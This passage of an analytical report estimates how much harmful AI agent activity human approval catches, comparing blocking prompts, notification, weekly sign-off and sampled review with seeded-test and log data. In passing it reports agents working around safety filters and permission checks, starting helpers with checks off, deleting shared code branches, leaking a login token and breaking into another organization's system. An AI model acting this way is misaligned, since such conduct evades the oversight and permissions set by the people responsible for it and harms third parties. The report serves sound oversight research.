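Ranking approvers takes more seeded requests than estimating their average. The reliability of a ranking depends on how much of the variation in people's scores reflects real differences between them rather than luck, and reliability is that share. In the first half-year of the airport data, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication. By the last half-year, 189 were needed, because so many screeners scored near the top that their scores hardly differed. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324 images.

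The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

If 100 seeded requests give a reliability of 0.7, then 50 give 0.54 and ten give 0.19. Office managers may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, in which case fewer requests would be enough. But if a company seeded ten requests per manager and disciplined the lowest scorer, that manager's score would mostly reflect bad luck.

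### What ordinary logs can show

Logs cost almost nothing and cover every request, so they are worth reading between tests.

| Log record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Someone who approved a 60-word request in two seconds didn't read it | Whether someone who took 30 seconds was reading or on the phone |
| Refusal rate | Roughly the false-stop rate, because nearly all requests are harmless | Whether the refusals included the harmful requests |
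| Evidence opened | How often the approver looked at the invoice or file | Whether they understood it |
| Behavior late in a shift | Faster decisions or fewer refusals | Whether the approver was tired or the requests had changed |

Some log figures set an upper limit on the catch rate. If only the attached invoice reveals a forgery, and the manager opens 30% of attachments, the manager can catch at most about 30% of such forgeries, unless something in the request leads them to open suspicious attachments more often. The log can't show how far the actual catch rate falls below that limit. Longer decision times don't guarantee a higher catch rate either, since Yan's participants took longer over each prompt after automatic review but caught no more.

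Airports could measure fatigue only because they had planted images. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload found 2% fewer planted items after ten minutes, and then declined increasingly fast. The EU allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Detecting a drop in the detection rate from 80% to 78% would take about 6,500 planted items in each period. An ordinary company can't measure a change that small, but if it noticed that its manager decides twice as fast after four o'clock, it could run more tests then.

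### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

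Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The article sets no minimum for how many wrong matches either person must catch. Two people who each catch 20% of wrong matches would together catch 36%, even if their misses were independent.

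These duties do not apply yet. An amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets the following dates:

- December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.
- August 2, 2030, for providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, even if the systems were already in use.

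Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act has no legal category for agents and regulates them by what they do. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that pays invoices generally isn't unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The small company's office manager would probably have no duties under the article.

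Neither article requires a measured catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether staff know about automation bias and whether a stop button exists. Or researchers could test whether overseers detect errors. The paper describes checklists as cheap but possibly ineffective, and tests as informative but expensive and hard to transfer from one setting to another. In Skitka's experiments, students who had learned about automation bias still missed as many unannounced events as before, which is a reason to doubt the checklist.

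The cost objection seems weaker for agent approvals than for most AI oversight. Approval requests already pass through software that could insert seeded ones, and the right response to a forged invoice is clear, unlike the answer to a question about fairness. A draft European standard on human oversight could settle what counts as sufficient evidence. Its public enquiry ran until October 7, 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). EU aviation rules already require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold at spotting planted images.

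Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by its media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regularly auditing whether that oversight works. It suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how fast they respond, and whose decisions differ markedly from everyone else's. All three measures come from logs, and the framework's guidance on oversight mentions neither seeded tests nor catch rates. The last measure could easily mislead a company, because if most approvers click through without reading, the one who stands out may be the only one checking the agent's actions.

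## What would each kind of approval catch for the same agent?

The catch rates for the four kinds of approval come from different people doing different work, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Applying all four kinds to one agent is fairer. Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a week. Of these, 720 cross a permission boundary, such as by reaching a blocked website, and five are harmful. Under mid-range assumptions, blocking pre-approval stops about 15% of the harmful actions, and each of the other three kinds prevents or repairs less than 10%.

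The figures of 10,000 and 720 come from a snapshot of Codex by Trębacz and colleagues, who call it illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the use and the settings. They don't state what period the snapshot covers, so we assume it is a week. We also assume that there are five harmful actions.

### How often agents do harm

Nobody seems to have published the share of real agent actions that are harmful, but several other figures give a rough idea.

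In the snapshot, OpenAI's automatic reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests. If all seven were harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests as it did in OpenAI's test on artificial cases, the 720 contained about eight harmful requests. The true number may well be lower, because in another sample the reviewer denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved, a rate that would produce six or seven denials in 720. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code's automatic reviewer, contain a denial. These denials are just as hard to interpret. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in an earlier test, and at that rate mistakes alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 actions.

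Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a lower figure. Internal monitoring found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). Anthropic also reported a rate below 0.01% for similar behavior by Claude Opus 5. If each completion contains one action, that is fewer than one action in 10,000. But the figure covers a narrow kind of misconduct and excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster.

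Irreversible actions are more common. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by the company's business customers and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agent here would take 80 irreversible actions a week. Most are presumably harmless, since emailing customers is often the agent's job. Claude also judged each call separately and couldn't always tell real work from a test. The study lists the most common reasons people interrupt Claude Code, led by supplying missing context or corrections (32%). None of these reasons is a dangerous action, so interruptions don't provide a count of harm either.

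Benchmarks report much higher rates because they define misbehavior more broadly. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and created unrequested test or draft scripts, which are a nuisance at most, in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Collections of incidents contain real harm but don't show how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) gathered 547 confirmed safety failures from GitHub and found that the most consequential arose during ordinary tasks, not from deliberate misuse.

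A rate of five harmful actions in 10,000 is compatible with all of this, but it could easily be ten times too high or too low. The estimates below are therefore per 100 harmful actions, which at that rate is 20 weeks of the agent's work.

### The assumptions

The company sets up the four kinds of approval as follows:

- Under blocking pre-approval, the 720 actions wait for a person to say yes.
- Under notification, a person gets a notice of each of the 720 and has ten minutes to cancel it.
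- Under sampled review, a person reads a random 5% of each day's actions, or 500 a week.
- Under sign-off, a person checks the week's finished work on Friday. The 10,000 actions produce 200 pieces of work.

In the table, M marks a value measured on agent users, B a value borrowed from another field or from ordinary human work, and A an assumption.

| Input | Applies to | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
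| Harmful action crosses the boundary | Blocking, notification | 60% A | 80% A | 95% A |
| Prompts are still on | Blocking | 38% M | 75% M | 100% A |
| Person reads the notice | Notification | 20% A | 50% A | 82% B |
| Action is in the sample | Sampled review | 5% A | 5% A | 5% A |
| Reviewer completes the selected item | Sampled review | 26% B | 76% B | 100% B |
| Harm leaves a trace in the finished work | Sign-off | 30% A | 60% A | 90% A |
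| Someone reviews that piece of work | Sign-off | 39% M | 68% M | 89% B |
| Person objects to a harmful action they are shown | All four | 5% M | 25% M, B | 76% M |
| Refusal takes effect | Blocking | 90% A | 100% A | 100% A |
| Person cancels in time | Notification | 0% A | 33% A | 94% A |
| Harm is repairable within a day | Notification, sampled review | 20% A | 60% M | 90% A |
| Harm is repairable at the end of the week | Sign-off | 10% A | 40% A | 80% A |

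The objection rate is the same for all four kinds, so they differ only in the rest of the chain. Its low value is the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts, and its high value comes from the best screen tested by Hossain and colleagues. The middle value starts from the 60% of overreach that Yan's participants refused, and adjusting for the rarity of harm lowers this to 24–34%. Participants who checked finished work with Magentic-UI caught 54%, which the same adjustment lowers to 20–29%.

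The middle value may overstate how much blocking catches. Even with a quarter of the prompts bypassed, the approver answers 540 a week, or 108 each working day. If they arrive in one long session, the rate could be closer to 5%.

The middle value for prompts still on reflects the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts bypassed. Anthropic's study of business customers found something similar: a person was apparently involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These three shares are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

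The 60% for repair within a day comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, where 40% of the reports that recorded the outcome described losses that users couldn't fully undo. A data leak would be harder to repair than damage to files. Both review rates for sign-off come from one software company, which reviewed 89% of pull requests before their number tripled and 68% afterward.

Sampled review also depends on a complete log, which the estimate here assumes. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a separate batch in which one transcript recorded Claude breaking into another organization's system.

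### The middle case

The table shows what happens to 100 harmful actions when every input takes its middle value. "Never found" means that the approval step doesn't find the harm, though someone may still discover it another way, such as when a supplier complains.

| Kind | Stopped before effect | Found in time to repair | Found too late | Never found | Reviewer hours a week | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
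| Blocking pre-approval | 15 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 1.2–2.4 | Agent waits for each answer |
| Notification | 3 | 4 | 3 | 90 | 0.8 | Ten minutes before an action becomes final |
| Weekly sign-off | 0 | 4 | 6 | 90 | 9 | Harm found up to a week later |
| 5% sampled review | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 99 | 4 | Harm found up to a day later |

Blocking ranks first because a refusal at a prompt always stops the harmful action, whereas six of the ten harmful actions that sign-off finds can no longer be repaired. Sampled review ranks last because the sample leaves out 95 of every 100 harmful actions.

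The hours come from measured reading times. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 16 seconds with a plain prompt and 39 with a full log. For sign-off, the estimate is based on four minutes per piece of work, roughly what the Magentic-UI participants took. Much of that time would go on checking quality, which the company would probably do anyway.

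Notification uses reviewer time about as efficiently as blocking. Blocking takes 1.6 to 3.3 hours of reviewer time for each harmful action it stops, and notification takes 2.2 hours for each one it stops or finds in time to repair. Sign-off takes about 44 hours and sampled review about 140. If the agent took only one harmful action every two weeks, all of these figures would be ten times higher.

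The ranges around the middle case are very wide. With every input at its low value, blocking stops 1 harmful action in 100, and the other kinds of approval prevent or repair almost none. With every input at its high value, the figures are 72 for blocking, 59 for notification, 49 for sign-off and 3 for sampled review. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst or best at once. In the high case for blocking, the approver would also spend 6.6 hours a week on prompts and, at the false-stop rate for that screen, would wrongly refuse about 100 harmless requests.

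### Where the ranking changes

The next table shows how many of 100 harmful actions each kind of approval prevents or reveals in time to repair. Only one condition changes at a time.

| Condition | Blocking | Notification | Sign-off | Sampled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 15 | 7 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Ten times more requests | 3.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Harm that nobody can undo | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
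| Plainly worded request | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Obscure command with a visible result | 8 | 18 | 10 | 0.3 |
| One recurring fault, with independent misses | 94 | 90 | 88 | 35 |
| One recurring fault, with the same miss every time | 25 | 24 | 24 | 19 |

#### Ten times more requests

Suppose the company tightens the boundary so that 7,200 of the 10,000 actions need approval. Coverage improves, with 95% of harmful actions now crossing the boundary, but the approver has to answer more than 1,000 prompts a day even if a quarter are bypassed. If the objection rate falls to the testers' 5%, the prompts block slightly fewer harmful actions than sign-off does. With the original boundary, prompts and sign-off block the same number when approvers object to about 7% of harmful requests. Anthropic's testers objected more often than that on average (13.6%) but less often late in a session. Notification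 is the weaker of the two safeguards for the 720 actions even before the change, and with 7,200 notices a week the person is likely to read few of them (20% in this example).

#### Harm that nobody can undo

If the harm can't be repaired, sign-off and sampled review prevent none of it, and notification prevents only what the person cancels within ten minutes, so only blocking prevents much harm. The company could also ask for approval less often by blocking only irreversible actions. If those make up 0.8% of this agent's actions and the software can recognize them in advance, this would produce 80 requests a week, which would take about 44 minutes to answer even with the fuller screen.

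Sign-off can avert as much harm as blocking when most of the harm can be undone. If approvers refuse 13.6% of harmful requests, as the testers did, and reviewers recognize 25% of the harm in finished work, sign-off and blocking avert equal amounts when 80% of the harm can still be repaired on Friday.

#### Plain requests and obscure commands

For a plainly worded request, such as a $25 purchase, the table uses an objection rate of 34%, the upper end of the adjusted range from Yan's study. Blocking and notification catch more at this rate, but sign-off catches the same amount because the reviewer sees the result rather than the request.

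The order can reverse when a command is obscure. A person may not understand a script that deletes a folder but can see afterwards that the folder is missing. In the table, approvers refuse 13.6% of such commands, while people who see the result recognize the harm 60% of the time. The 60% is a guess, set below the 83% of users in the file-damage reports who noticed the loss immediately. Notification does best in this case, provided that the notice describes the result ("312 files deleted") and not the command. Notification does better than blocking if people recognize more than about 28% of the harmful results, and sign-off does better than blocking if they recognize more than half.

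#### A recurring fault

Some faults happen every time the same conditions arise. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated ten destructive incidents and ran two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, through them without anyone approving their actions. Both agents repeated one incident, a deletion involving placeholder files, in every session. Across the other nine incidents, neither agent caused harm in any of its 27 sessions.

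Suppose all 100 harmful actions come from one fault that recurs five times a week, and the company fixes it as soon as someone finds it. If the person has an independent chance of recognizing it each time, even sampled review prevents 35 of the 100, and the other three kinds prevent about 90. A month's delay matters much less in this case because one discovery ends the problem.

If the reviewer instead always recognizes a quarter of such faults and never recognizes the rest, the four kinds of approval prevent between 19 and 25 faults on average, so the choice of reviewer matters more than the kind of approval. The placeholder incident may be an example of a fault that a reviewer would never recognize. Neither agent detected a hazard that passed the user's own check, such as a placeholder with the right checksum (a number used to confirm that a file is intact), and a person relying on that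 check would also miss it every week.

### Combining two kinds

Suppose the company uses blocking and also has someone sign off the week's work. Of 100 harmful actions, 60 reach the approver, who stops 15 and wrongly approves 45. The other 40 never produce a prompt, so 85 harmful actions go ahead. If the two people's misses are independent, the person signing off finds 8.7 of the 85, and the company can repair the harm from 3.5. Together, blocking and sign-off stop or repair the harm from 18.5 actions, compared with 15 for blocking alone.

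The misses are unlikely to be independent. When Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed a dangerous command, testers caught it at only about two fifths of their usual rate. If the same reduction applies to the 45 wrongly approved actions, sign-off finds 5.8 actions instead of 8.7, and repairs fall from 3.5 to 2.3. The combination then averts 17.3.

| Second check | Averted by sign-off | Averted in total |
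|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 |
| Independent misses | 3.5 | 18.5 |
| Partly shared misses | 2.3 | 17.3 |
| Same person, who repeats every miss | 1.6 | 16.6 |

If the two checks miss some of the same problems, about 70% of what sign-off finds comes from the 40 actions that the approver never saw. A second check is therefore more useful when the company applies it to work that bypassed the first, such as sessions run with approval prompts off, than when it repeats the first check on everything.

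### The input that matters most

The number of harmful actions that blocking approval stops, out of 100, depends most on the objection rate. The table shows how that number changes when one input goes from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Person objects to a harmful action they are shown | 3 | 46 |
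| Prompts are still on | 8 | 20 |
| Harmful action crosses the boundary | 11 | 18 |
| Refusal takes effect | 14 | 15 |

The objection rate also has the largest effect on notification, which goes from 1.5 to 22, and on sign-off, which goes from 0.8 to 12. For sampled review, sample size matters more. Reviewing every action instead of 5% would raise the number found in time to repair from 0.6 to 11, but would take about 80 hours a week.

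The assumed number of harmful actions hardly affects the ranking, because it changes the share each kind of approval catches only by making harmful actions rarer or more common. But it does determine whether the work is worthwhile. At five harmful actions a week, blocking stops about 39 a year and misses 221. At one every two weeks, it stops about four a year and takes the same 60 to 130 hours of reading.
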